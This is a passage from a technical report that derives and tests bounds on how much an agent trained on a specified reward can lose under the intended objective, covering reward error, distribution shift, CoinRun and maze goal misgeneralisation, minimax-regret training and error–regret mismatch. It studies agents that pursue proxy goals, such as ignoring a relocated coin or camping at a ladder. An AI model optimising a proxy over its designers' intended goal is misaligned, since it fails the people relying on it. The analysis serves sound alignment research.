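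Both versions can be far too pessimistic. Potential shaping can make ε large without changing any policy's regret, so an analyst should remove it before measuring ε. Even without shaping, a large error may be harmless. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in arbitrary environments, because in some environments every policy earns the same return. This objection does not apply to the lower bound for STARC distances, because that bound is specific to each environment.

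### Choosing the scale

Bad units also make the bound worse than it needs to be. Take three policies, F, G and H, and suppose training returns G.

| Policy | J_U | J_S | J_U − J_S | J_U − 0.1J_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 100 | −90 | 0 |
| G (deployed) | 6 | 61 | −55 | −0.1 |
| H | 2 | 19 | −17 | 0.1 |

The total error T is 4. The optimisation gap O is 39 and the spread of S − U is 73, so their sum gives a bound of 112, which is too loose to be useful. But the specified objective S is close to ten times the intended objective U. If the analyst divides S by 10, O falls to 3.9 and the spread to 0.2, which gives a bound of 4.1.

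The same argument works for any positive multiplier a, so T is at most the smallest value, over all a above 0, of

**aO + spread(J_U − aJ_S)**

Here a = 0.097 gives a bound of 4.0, which equals T. As a approaches 0, S drops out and the bound approaches the range of J_U. The smallest bound that rescaling can give is therefore no larger than that range, though it may be a limit that no particular a reaches. For the delivery robot, every positive a gives a bound above 16, so S adds nothing to what the owner already knew from the range. Finding the best a requires knowing J_U, or at least limits on it, for every policy, so rescaling cannot make up for missing evidence about U.

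### When the specified objective has a clear winner

The opening example went wrong because a terrible policy scored almost as well on S as the best one. Suppose instead that one deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation, scores at least Δ > 0 higher on S than every other deterministic policy. Let R be the range of J_U, and let the deployed policy be a mixture that picks a deterministic policy at random at the start and then follows it.

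Let q be the probability that the mixture draws something other than π_S. Each such draw costs at least Δ on S, so O ≥ qΔ, and therefore q ≤ O/Δ. Each such draw also costs at most R on U compared with π_S, so the mixture is worth at most qR less than π_S, which is no more than (R/Δ)O. Since π_S itself loses N:

**T ≤ N + (R/Δ)O**

For policies a and b, Δ is 0.1, R is 10 and R/Δ is 100. The bound is 0 + 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is exact. O and Δ are both in units of S, so multiplying S by a positive constant does not change the bound. R/Δ serves as the exchange rate, so the analyst does not have to choose one.

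For a milder case, suppose the delivery robot races perfectly nine days out of ten and takes its wrong turns on the tenth. Δ is 4, R is 16 and O is 0.4, so the bound is 12 + 4 × 0.4 = 13.6. The robot's average under U is 4.6, so T is 12.4.

However, the condition has limited practical use. If O is Δ or more, the second term is at least R and the bound is no tighter than the range. Any deterministic policy other than π_S has an O of at least Δ, so the bound helps only with agents that randomise and follow π_S most of the time.

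The result also covers policies that randomise at each step, because in a finite environment each of them has the same expected scores as some mixture of deterministic policies. But Δ can be tiny, since it cannot be larger than the smallest drop in expected S that a mistake can cause. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. One of them may differ from π_S only in a cell that the agent enters once in 10,000 runs. If the mistake there lowers S by one point, Δ is at most 0.0001, and an O of 0.0001 is enough to make the bound useless.

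### A bound from the distance between preferences

Sourbut and colleagues use their measure of alignment to bound the loss. They assume a finite set of outcomes, and they assume nothing about how anyone trained the agents. Their theorem covers any number of principals, each with one agent. For a single principal and agent it reduces to:

T ≤ rO + 4Km̂(1 − alignment)

Here m̂ is the size of U after subtracting its central value, m is the size of S measured the same way, and r = m̂/m converts points of S into points of U. K is a number large enough that any two normalised utility functions differ at each outcome by at most K times the distance between them. If size means the square root of the sum of squares, K = 1 is enough. The paper's agents have their own utility functions, and S stands in for those functions here.

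The proof repeats the O + 2ε argument. Let d be the distance between the normalised versions of U and S. Normalised U exceeds normalised S by at most Kd at the principal's best outcome, and falls short of it by at most Kd at the outcome that occurs. The principal's normalised loss is therefore at most the agent's plus 2Kd. Multiplying by m̂ converts the bound to units of U. Since alignment is 1 − d/2, the added term 2Km̂d equals 4Km̂(1 − alignment).

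In the earlier example, A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 8 under U and score 8, 9 and 7 on S, so m̂ is 2.83, r is 2 and alignment is 0.13. If C is deployed, O is 2 and the bound is 2 × 2 + 4 × 2.83 × 0.87, or about 13.8. T is only 2, and it could not exceed 4, the range of J_U. Calculating the spread directly with the same multiplier of 2 gives a smaller bound, 4 + 6 = 10, but this is also above the range and so doesn't narrow down T. A distance combines the disagreement at all outcomes into one number, so the theorem's bound must hold even if most of the disagreement falls on the two outcomes that matter.

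That allowance loosens the bound more as the number of outcomes grows. With one principal and utilities drawn from a normal distribution, as in their experiments, the alignment term alone typically exceeds the whole range of U unless alignment is above about 0.75 for ten outcomes, or about 0.95 for a thousand.

### Several people with several agents

With several principals, Sourbut and colleagues measure the loss in welfare, which is the average of the principals' utilities. A group of agents can lose welfare even if every agent serves its own principal perfectly, because the agents may get in each other's way. The full bound is the sum of three parts:

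- The average over principals of 4Km̂ᵢ(1 − alignmentᵢ), where i stands for a principal and their agent.
- r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)], which limits the agents' own loss of welfare.
- A remainder for agents that give their principals unequal weight.

In the middle part, w⋆ is the highest average utility the agents could reach, and w₀ is the lowest in any Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The quantity w_ε is the lowest average when each agent may fall short of its best response by a certain share. Collective capability, CC, measures how well the agents cooperate on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle part divides O into losses from individual mistakes and from failing to cooperate. The factor r\* lies between the smallest and largest of the principals' ratios rᵢ = m̂ᵢ/mᵢ.

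In the worked example, two self-driving cars each choose a motorway or a beachfront road, and the two passengers' preferences differ from those of the cars.

| Routes taken | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First motorway, second beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First beachfront, second motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

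Each car prefers the motorway whatever the other car does, so both take it and the passengers get an average of 2.5. The average would have been 5 if the first car had taken the beachfront road, so the loss is 2.5.

The passengers' alignments with their cars are 1/3 and 5/6, their utility functions have sizes 1 and 3, and K is 1. The alignment part is therefore (4/2) × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6), or 2.33. The cars make no individual mistakes, but they average 3 where they could have averaged 4. This loss and the remainder together come to 1.33 for any choice of r\*. The bound is 3.67, slightly more than 3.5, the largest loss that any outcome in the table could cause. (The paper's appendix gives the ratios r₁ and r₂ as 1 and 1/3, but by its own definition they are 1/3 and 1. The printed values would make the bound 2.33, which is less than the actual loss.)

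The remainder is needed even if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences. Suppose two principals would get 4 each from one plan, and 5 and 0 from another. The first agent has its principal's preferences but measures them on a scale ten times as large. The agents value the plans at 40 + 4 = 44 and 50 + 0 = 50, so if they agree to maximise their total, they choose the second plan. The principals' average falls from 4 to 2.5, even though the agents are perfectly aligned and there is no optimisation gap. The remainder can be zero if all the ratios rᵢ are equal or if all the agents want the same thing.

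Small individual gaps are also less reassuring when several agents interact. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any tolerance, however small, there is a game in which every agent is within that fraction of its best response and yet welfare is close to the lowest possible. The fraction is measured against what an agent could earn given the others' choices, and if the others have chosen badly, even a perfect response may earn very little. Policy b likewise had a small shortfall by one measure and a very large loss by another.

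The main experiment used 25 random games at each setting, with about ten outcomes each. It varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The trends were the same in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser, especially when the fixed measures were low. Since the theorem is proved, such tests can only show how loose its bounds are, and only for random games in which agents do not randomise.

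### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a slight error in the reward makes an agent behave as badly as possible. This seems at first to contradict all these bounds. The paper studies rewards that credit a step towards a goal as though it were the goal. A designer may add such credit deliberately to speed up learning, or it can come from people's feedback. Someone comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, and a standard learning method may then treat the position itself as rewarding.

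Their environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability p at each step and reaches an instrumental goal, which gives −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives M and returns it to the common state. The score is the average reward per step.

With M = 20 and p = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. Its average is (20 − 1)/17 = 1.12. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever averages −1, the lowest possible. J_U therefore has a range of 2.12.

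The value V of a state is how much more reward than the long-run average an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards. Marklund and colleagues define the confused reward as (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, up to a shift and a positive scale factor, so β is the degree of confusion. Their formulas imply that the agent switches from always moving on to staying at the instrumental goal when β passes 0.126. At that point the quantities are as follows, with values measured relative to the common state.

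| State | True reward (U) | Value V | Confused reward (S) | U − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.24 | −2.24 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.86 | 0.14 |

Staying at the instrumental goal and always moving on both earn 1.24 per step on S, and O is 0 for both. An agent that stays loses 2.12 points of true reward. The per-step bound is the largest value of U − S minus the smallest, 0.14 + 2.24 = 2.38, which is above the actual loss.

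The discrepancies of the two policies give an exact answer. D is 1.12 − 1.24 = −0.12 for always moving on and −1 − 1.24 = −2.24 for staying, a difference of 2.12. The theorem holds, with equality at the tie.

The error of 2.24 at the instrumental goal is small compared with the reward of 20 at the terminal goal, but it is larger than the range of scores the agent can attain. The agent can collect the reward of 20 at most once every 17 steps on average, so the choice of policy changes the score by at most 2.12. For every M and p, if the instrumental goal is the only state with the wrong reward, the error needed to trap the agent is (1 + 2p)/(1 + p) times the range of J_U, and therefore exceeds that range. Dividing the error by the attainable range, as Skalse and colleagues recommend for losses, would have shown that it was serious.

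Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion β, however small, the best policy under the confused reward is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and p is small enough. For example, when β is 0.01, M is 100,000 and p is 0.003, the range of J_U is about 299. The value of the instrumental goal is about 99,400, so the confusion adds 1% of that, or roughly 994, to the reward there, which is more than three times the range.

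They identify two features that make an environment sensitive to this confusion. First, states with high reward are hard to revisit, which keeps the range of J_U small compared with individual rewards. Second, states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit, so an agent can collect the erroneous reward at every step. They find both features in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder that it should have used to reach a key. They also caution that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be exact blends of reward and value.

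When confusion is just below the threshold, the danger is instead that a small O can accompany a large T. At β = 0.12, always moving on is the best policy under both objectives, so N is 0. It earns 1.235 per step on S, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.132, so Δ is 0.103 and R/Δ is about 20. If training returns the policy that stays, O is 0.103 but T is 2.12, just as policy b had an O of 0.1 and a T of 10.

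## Estimating the optimisation gap

To compute a bound on T that includes O, an analyst needs a value for O, which is the best attainable J_S minus the deployed policy's J_S. The analyst can estimate the deployed policy's score by running the policy many times and averaging the results. The best attainable score is that of π_S, which is usually unknown, so the analyst has to bound that score instead.

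### Limits from above and below

Suppose a task has a maximum score of 100. The deployed policy averages 83, and the best policy anyone has found averages 90. The best attainable score is then between 90 and 100, so the optimisation gap O is between 7 and 17.

A bound on T has to use the larger number. A team that reports O as 7 is assuming that no policy can score above 90. If nobody had found a policy better than the deployed one, assuming that the best known policy is the best possible would put O at 0.

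The simplest upper limit is a score that no outcome can exceed, like the 100 here. It may be far above what any policy can achieve, for instance if the task is sometimes impossible. Analysts can often get a tighter upper limit by solving a *relaxed problem*, which is the original with an obstacle removed, because its best score is at least as high as the original's. The delivery robot scores 30 points minus one per minute, and its fastest conceivable trip is a straight line at top speed with no wait for lifts. If that trip would take 4 minutes, no policy can score above 26. The racing policy scores 25, so the best achievable score is between 25 and 26. The deployed robot scores 21, so O is between 4 and 5.

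An *optimality certificate* gives an upper bound on the best possible score without solving the problem. It assigns each state s a number V(s) that is never below 0, such that for every action, the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state is at most V(s). The expected reward at each step is then no more than the expected drop in V. Since V can't fall below 0, a policy's expected total reward can't exceed the V of the starting state. For the robot, V can be 30 minus the straight-line minutes remaining, and 0 after delivery. Each minute of driving loses one point and raises V by at most one, so the condition holds, and V at the start is again 26. The method requires knowing how the environment responds to every action.

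Sampling error widens the range. If scores run from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is at most 50, so an average over 400 runs has a standard error of at most 2.5. With an allowance of two standard errors, the deployed policy's true average might be as low as 78 and O as high as 22. The average of 90 also has sampling error. If the team picked that policy as the best of many candidates, luck probably raised its score, so the team should measure it again on fresh runs.

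Even an exact value of O doesn't show whether the agent does any good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this objection to all measures of distance from the best case. They propose comparing the agent's performance with the *baseline value*, what the designers would get if they deployed no agent. For example, a policy that scores 83 helps if the task would score 80 without an agent but does harm if it would score 88, even though O is between 7 and 17 in both cases.

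Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point for judging how bad a harmful agent is. This is the *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but by only a tiny part of the distance between the baseline and the orthogonal value. Both values are defined under the true reward, so the comparison also applies to J_U and T.

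### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

To reduce O, a team needs to know where it comes from. Its division into approximation, estimation and optimisation error, described earlier, is due to Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They work with losses, where lower is better, and compare four models by their expected loss on the true distribution:

- f\*, the best function of any kind
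- f\*_F, the best function in the family F that the designers chose
- f_n, the function in F that best fits the n training examples
- f̃_n, the function that the training algorithm returns

Approximation error is the loss of f\*_F minus that of f\*. Estimation error is the loss of f_n minus that of f\*_F, and optimisation error is the loss of f̃_n minus that of f_n. The three add up to the loss of f̃_n minus that of f\*.

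As noted earlier, optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues mark it as nonnegative.

For example, suppose a model predicts how many minutes the robot will wait for a lift. The model has no inputs, so it is a single number w, and its loss is the squared error. The true average wait is 1 minute, but the waits in the training sample average 1.5. Training starts at w = 0 and gradually moves w towards 1.5, and the engineer stops it when w reaches 1.2.

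| Model | w | Training loss above the minimum | True loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible (f\* and f\*_F) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Best fit to the sample (f_n) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stopped early (f̃_n) | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Approximation error is 0, estimation error is 0.25 and optimisation error is 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21. The total is 0.04.

The optimisation error can be negative even when averaged over random training sets, as Bottou and Bousquet do with each error. Suppose the sample average varies around 1 with a variance of 0.25, and training always stops 80% of the way from 0 to the sample average. The best fit then has an average excess loss of 0.25. The early-stopped model has an average excess loss of 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.20, so its optimisation error averages −0.05.

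A model can satisfy its objective without all three errors being zero, contrary to what Maier and colleagues state, because errors of opposite sign can cancel. If the engineer had stopped training at exactly w = 1, the estimation error would be 0.25 and the optimisation error −0.25, yet the model would be the best possible. The mistake doesn't affect their broader conclusion that trained models almost never reach the optimum, because such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

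Bottou and Bousquet avoid the problem by separating the tolerance ρ from the optimisation error. The tolerance limits how far the model's training loss can be above the minimum, and it can't be negative. Optimisation error concerns the true loss, and they make no claim about its sign. For models that are linear in d parameters, have a bounded loss and are trained on n examples, they show that estimation and optimisation error together are at most a constant times the sum ρ + √(d/n). If √(d/n) is 0.1, reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this bound by less than 10%, while using a hundred times as many examples would reduce √(d/n) to 0.01.

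They then consider a team that runs out of computing time before it runs out of data. Ordinary gradient descent uses every example for each update, whereas stochastic gradient descent uses one random example. The stochastic method takes much longer to minimise the training loss. But according to their asymptotic analysis, halving the target for excess true loss only doubles its running time. The same change more than doubles the running time of ordinary gradient descent, and more than quadruples it if the estimation error falls slowly with more data. The method that is worst at minimising the training loss can therefore produce the best model, and a training loss close to its minimum is weak evidence that O is small.

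### From training to deployment

A team usually measures O in training or testing, but T depends on what happens in deployment. Let R be the range of S, the highest possible score minus the lowest. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all policies, between a policy's outcome distributions in training and in deployment. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

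A shift of δ can change a policy's expected score by at most Rδ. In the worst case the deployed policy loses Rδ and some other policy gains Rδ, so:

**O in deployment ≤ O in training + 2Rδ**

With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and a training gap of 0.02, the limit is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. A gap this large can occur. Suppose the deployed policy scores 0.50 in training and a rival scores 0.52. If 5% of the deployed policy's outcomes change from a score of 1 to 0, and 5% of the rival's change from 0 to 1, they score 0.45 and 0.57, a gap of 0.12.

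The bound is tighter if only the frequency of situations changes and the policy can tell which situation it is in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a proof that the regret of such a policy over a mixture of situations is the average of its regrets in the individual situations, if Π allows any combination of behaviours. Each of these regrets lies between 0 and R, so a shift of δ changes their average by at most Rδ. In the example, this lowers the bound from 0.12 to 0.07.

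In practice δ is rarely known, because it has to cover every policy, including ones nobody has run. A new staircase, for example, affects a robot that would use it much more than one that wouldn't. Small changes also accumulate. If each step of a task can go differently with probability 0.001, δ can reach 0.095 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000.

Data can show that δ is large but can hardly show that it is small. If a classifier has to tell training records from deployment records, given equal numbers of each, it can be right at most (1 + δ)/2 of the time. A classifier that is right 60% of the time therefore shows that δ is at least 0.2. One that is right only 50% of the time doesn't show that δ is small, because a better classifier might succeed. Before deployment, there are no deployment records to test. Afterwards, the team doesn't need δ, because it can measure J_S(π̂) in deployment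 and subtract it from an upper limit on the best score there.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known early example of a gap that appears only after training. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

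The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but behaved as though its goal were to move right, a failure they call *goal misgeneralisation*. The specified objective rewards the coin wherever it is, so under this report's definitions the lost points add to O. (Whether the failure counts as "inner" or "outer" is a separate question.)

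The shift bound would have been no use as a warning. Training levels never had a coin in the middle, so δ is close to 1 and the bound exceeds 10 points, which is the whole range of scores.

Scores alone can also hide the failure, because the coin is often in the agent's path. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. At 10 points per coin, the standard agent averaged 5.9, so O was at most 4.1. Finding out why the agent loses points requires watching what it does. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin.

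When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Another of Langosco's tests needed more variety. A mouse that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. The amount of variety that works in one environment is therefore a poor guide to how much another needs.

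### Training on the worst levels

A designer can have an algorithm look for the right cases instead of hoping that the training levels include enough of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises the average score over a fixed distribution of levels. The alternative, *minimax expected regret*, minimises the agent's regret on whichever levels make it largest.

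The paper's theorems concern a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best score on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and suppose the two goals do not conflict in any other level. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training can return any policy within ε of the best.

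The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, the usual objective allows a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and loses more than βC in deployment. Such a policy loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing training level and nothing on the others, so its training gap is at most α. If α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy with a training gap of 0.01 can have a deployment gap of more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on which goal the learning algorithm tends to find first.

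The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a gap of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. If a policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture, and the designer doesn't need to know δ.

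This guarantee holds only if the levels met in deployment are among those the search can reach and the reward is correct on the rare levels it finds. If the reward is wrong there, O may be small while N is large. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short of the worst levels. If the policy can't see everything about its level, the bound also includes the smallest worst-case regret that any fixed policy could achieve.

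In the experiments, a mouse moved through small mazes in three environments. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first environment and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time. The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1.

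They compared training on a fixed distribution with two methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret. A form of prioritised level replay stores such levels from the training distribution and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. The first uses a graph algorithm to find the maximum score for each maze, then subtracts the agent's average score from it. The second replaces the true maximum with the highest score any run has achieved on that level, which gives only a lower limit on regret, as the score of 90 did in the opening example.

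Training on the fixed distribution failed until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and key environments, and until about 1% were in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with the true maximum did well in all three environments at every positive proportion α of distinguishing levels, including 1 in 100,000. Its edits in these tests couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, it avoided the failure even at α = 0.

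With the second estimate, ACCEL did worse on keys and chests than training on the fixed distribution did. The mouse rarely gets a high score by chance when a maze has only 3 chests, so the best recorded score stays low, the estimated regret is small, and the search drops the levels that the mouse most needs. The strongest results relied on the exact maximum score for every maze, which the researchers included to imitate a better estimator than anyone has in practice.

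Searching for levels with low scores instead of high regret wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers show that goal misgeneralisation can still occur under this objective if even the best policy scores poorly on some levels. The search can then concentrate on those levels, where the agent gains little from learning the right goal.

### Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations

If a team can't train on the unfamiliar situations, it might try to predict the agent's behaviour there from its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far this can succeed under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as though it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effect of every decision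 in the training environment, and that the observers have full data on those effects.

Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have the blood pressure value coded Z = 1. In the training population, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system prescribes treatment 1 and its optimisation gap is 0. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets Z to 1.

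Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the training data equally well. In the first, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. If the first model is true but the system has learned the second, it switches to treatment 0 and loses 0.6 in expected success.

They prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision. The data show how each treatment works for the 40% of patients who already had Z = 1. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens when a drug changes their blood pressure, so their success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

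| Treatment | Successes with Z = 1 already | Unknown | Possible success rate on the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% of all patients | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% of all patients | 60% | 40% to 100% |

Observers can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. The system might believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0, so observers can't rule out either one. If 80% of patients had started with Z = 1, and the known successes were 20% of all patients for treatment 0 and 70% for treatment 1, the possible success rates would be 20% to 40% for treatment 0 and 70% to 90% for treatment 1, and the system would certainly avoid treatment 0.

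Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know only which part of the environment will change, and not how, no amount of data on past behaviour can rule out any decision the agent might make after the change. Data from the new environment can help, as can observing the agent in several environments where someone has fixed some of the same variables.

The assumption that the system maximises the utility the observers recorded is also strong, and it was false for the CoinRun agent. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that has learned its own idea of health. Without any assumption about how this relates to the recorded outcome, observers can't infer anything from its past behaviour about its choices for the new patients. Suppose instead that at least 90% of the patients whom doctors record as healthy are also healthy by the system's standard. The system might then believe that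 treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.64, or that treatment 0 is worse by as much as 0.82. Raising the 90% to 100% changes these limits only to 0.6 and 0.8, so observers still couldn't tell which treatment it would choose.

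## Estimating the specification gap from limited evidence

A computer can usually calculate S for any output. The specification gap N and the discrepancies D in the bounds on T also depend on U. The values of U mostly come from people who judge outputs one at a time, so a team can check S against U only on a sample.

The sample follows some reference distribution μ and might come from an earlier model, human workers or a fixed test set. It shows the average size of the errors in S under μ, but the bounds depend on the errors under π_U and π̂, which may produce quite different outputs.

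### From average error to a bound

For each output x, let e(x) = U(x) − S(x). D(π) is then the average of e over the outputs that π produces. Suppose π is never more than C times as likely as μ to produce an output. Then:

|D(π)| ≤ Σ π(x)|e(x)| ≤ C Σ μ(x)|e(x)| = Cε

Here ε is the mean absolute error under μ. The second step replaces π(x) with Cμ(x), which is at least as large for every x.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot has records from the careful policy, which breaks 1% of parcels. S is 100 points too high whenever a parcel breaks, so ε is 1. The racing policy breaks 20% of parcels, so C is 20 and |D| is at most 20. Its actual discrepancy is −20, so the bound is exact.

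This calculation treats "broken" and "unbroken" as the only possible outputs. If outputs also include the delivery time, C is infinite, because the careful robot never arrives in five minutes. The owner can ignore the time only because she knows that S scores it correctly. More generally, an analyst can group outputs that share the same error. Grouping never raises C and often lowers it a lot, but it requires knowing which outputs share an error, and a sample may not reveal that.

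The same argument bounds the total. If neither π_U nor π̂ is ever more than C times as likely as μ to produce an output, their probabilities for any output differ by at most Cμ(x), so D(π_U) − D(π̂) ≤ Cε and:

**T ≤ O + Cε**

Replacing π̂ with π_S removes O and gives N ≤ Cε, provided that C covers π_S. For the robot, the bound on T is 4 + 20 = 24, compared with 23 using the exact discrepancies. The bound on N is 20, and its actual value is 12.

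π_U is unknown, so the team can't check its coverage. The team can instead restrict Π to policies within a factor C of μ, but T then leaves out any better policy outside that limit.

Multiplying by C also magnifies sampling error. If the careful robot breaks 1% of parcels, it will still complete 300 deliveries without a breakage about 5% of the time. An owner with that record would estimate ε as 0, even though the racing policy's discrepancy is −20.

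### Three other measures of distance

A single output can make C very large. Other measures average over outputs and limit how far the mean error can differ from D(μ), which the team can estimate from its sample.

| Measure of distance from μ to π | Largest change in mean error | Assumption about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared divergence (χ²): the average under μ of (π/μ − 1)² | σ√χ² | Standard deviation σ under μ |
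| Total variation distance (TV) | B × TV | All errors lie in a range of width B |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL): the average under π of ln(π/μ) | σ√(2KL) | Light tails under μ, with scale σ |

The chi-squared bound follows from writing D(π) − D(μ) as the average under μ of the product (π/μ − 1)(e − D(μ)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares, which are √χ² and σ.

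The KL bound needs a stronger assumption. Light tails with scale σ means that ln E_μ[exp(λ(e − D(μ)))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, where E_μ is the average under μ. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. A standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan then gives, for every positive λ:

λ(D(π) − D(μ)) ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2

If we divide by λ and set λ = √(2KL)/σ, the upper bound on the rise in the mean becomes σ√(2KL). The same argument applied to −e bounds a fall in the mean. With σ = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the mean error can shift by at most 0.1 × √16 = 0.4.

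Which measure works best depends on the case. Between the careful and racing policies, D falls by 19 points. The chi-squared and total variation bounds are both exactly 19, but the KL bound is 46 because the only scale that a range of 100 points guarantees is 50.

For a policy far from μ, the order reverses. Suppose the errors are normal with a scale of 0.1, and π produces only outputs from a group whose total probability under μ is 1 in 2,981. The KL divergence is then 8 nats. The coverage bound is 238, the chi-squared bound is 5.5 and the KL bound is 0.4. The largest shift such a policy could cause is about 0.37. Total variation gives no bound, because normal errors have no finite range.

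The KL bound is nearly exact here, but it relies on an assumption about a group of outputs that the team has hardly seen. A sample of 1,000 from μ has a 72% chance of containing nothing from that group. If S were wrong by 100 points throughout the group, the assumption that errors have light tails at a scale of 0.1 would be false, and the team would probably not detect this.

### Fixed test sets

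Many benchmarks and preference datasets pair each prompt with fixed candidate responses, so evaluators never score what the model would write. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) applies the total variation (TV) bound to this case. He proves that if the prompts are the same and the loss lies between 0 and L, the average loss on the model's own responses differs from the average on the fixed ones by at most 2L × TV.

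The factor of 2 is needed only if losses can range from −L to L. If they range from 0 to L, with L = 1, a distance of 0.3 and a test-set loss of 0.02, the loss in deployment is at most 0.32 rather than 0.62.

For long responses, even the smaller bound is usually uninformative. A model rarely reproduces a stored response word for word, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows any loss from 0 to L. Grouping responses can help here too. Razeghi notes that a model with an unclear request may ask a question, answer tentatively, refuse or offer a limited alternative. If the loss depended only on that choice, an analyst could compare the frequencies of these four types instead of whole texts, but the wording usually matters as well. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the difference tends to be.

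The checked values of U may also be less certain than they look. Razeghi cites Buyl and colleagues, who found that in a large part of preference data the stated principles either conflict or do not favour either response. In those cases the annotator chose the label without guidance from the principles.

### Low average error with high regret

Suppose S is correct on 99.9% of outputs from μ and 20 points too high on the rest. The mean absolute error is just 0.02, but a policy that produces only the overrated outputs has a discrepancy of −20. C is 1,000 for this policy, so the coverage bound is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, which equals the size of the discrepancy.

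Making the errors rarer doesn't solve the problem. If S overrates one output in a million by 20, the mean error is only 0.00002, but a policy that produces only such outputs still has a discrepancy of −20. This is an *error–regret mismatch*, where a learned reward has very low error on its training distribution but still leads to a policy with high regret.

A small enough error does rule out the mismatch if μ gives every output a probability of at least p, because C is then at most 1/p and so N ≤ ε/p. This bound is of little use for text. If there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses, the least likely has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and ε must be even smaller to guarantee that N is below 1.

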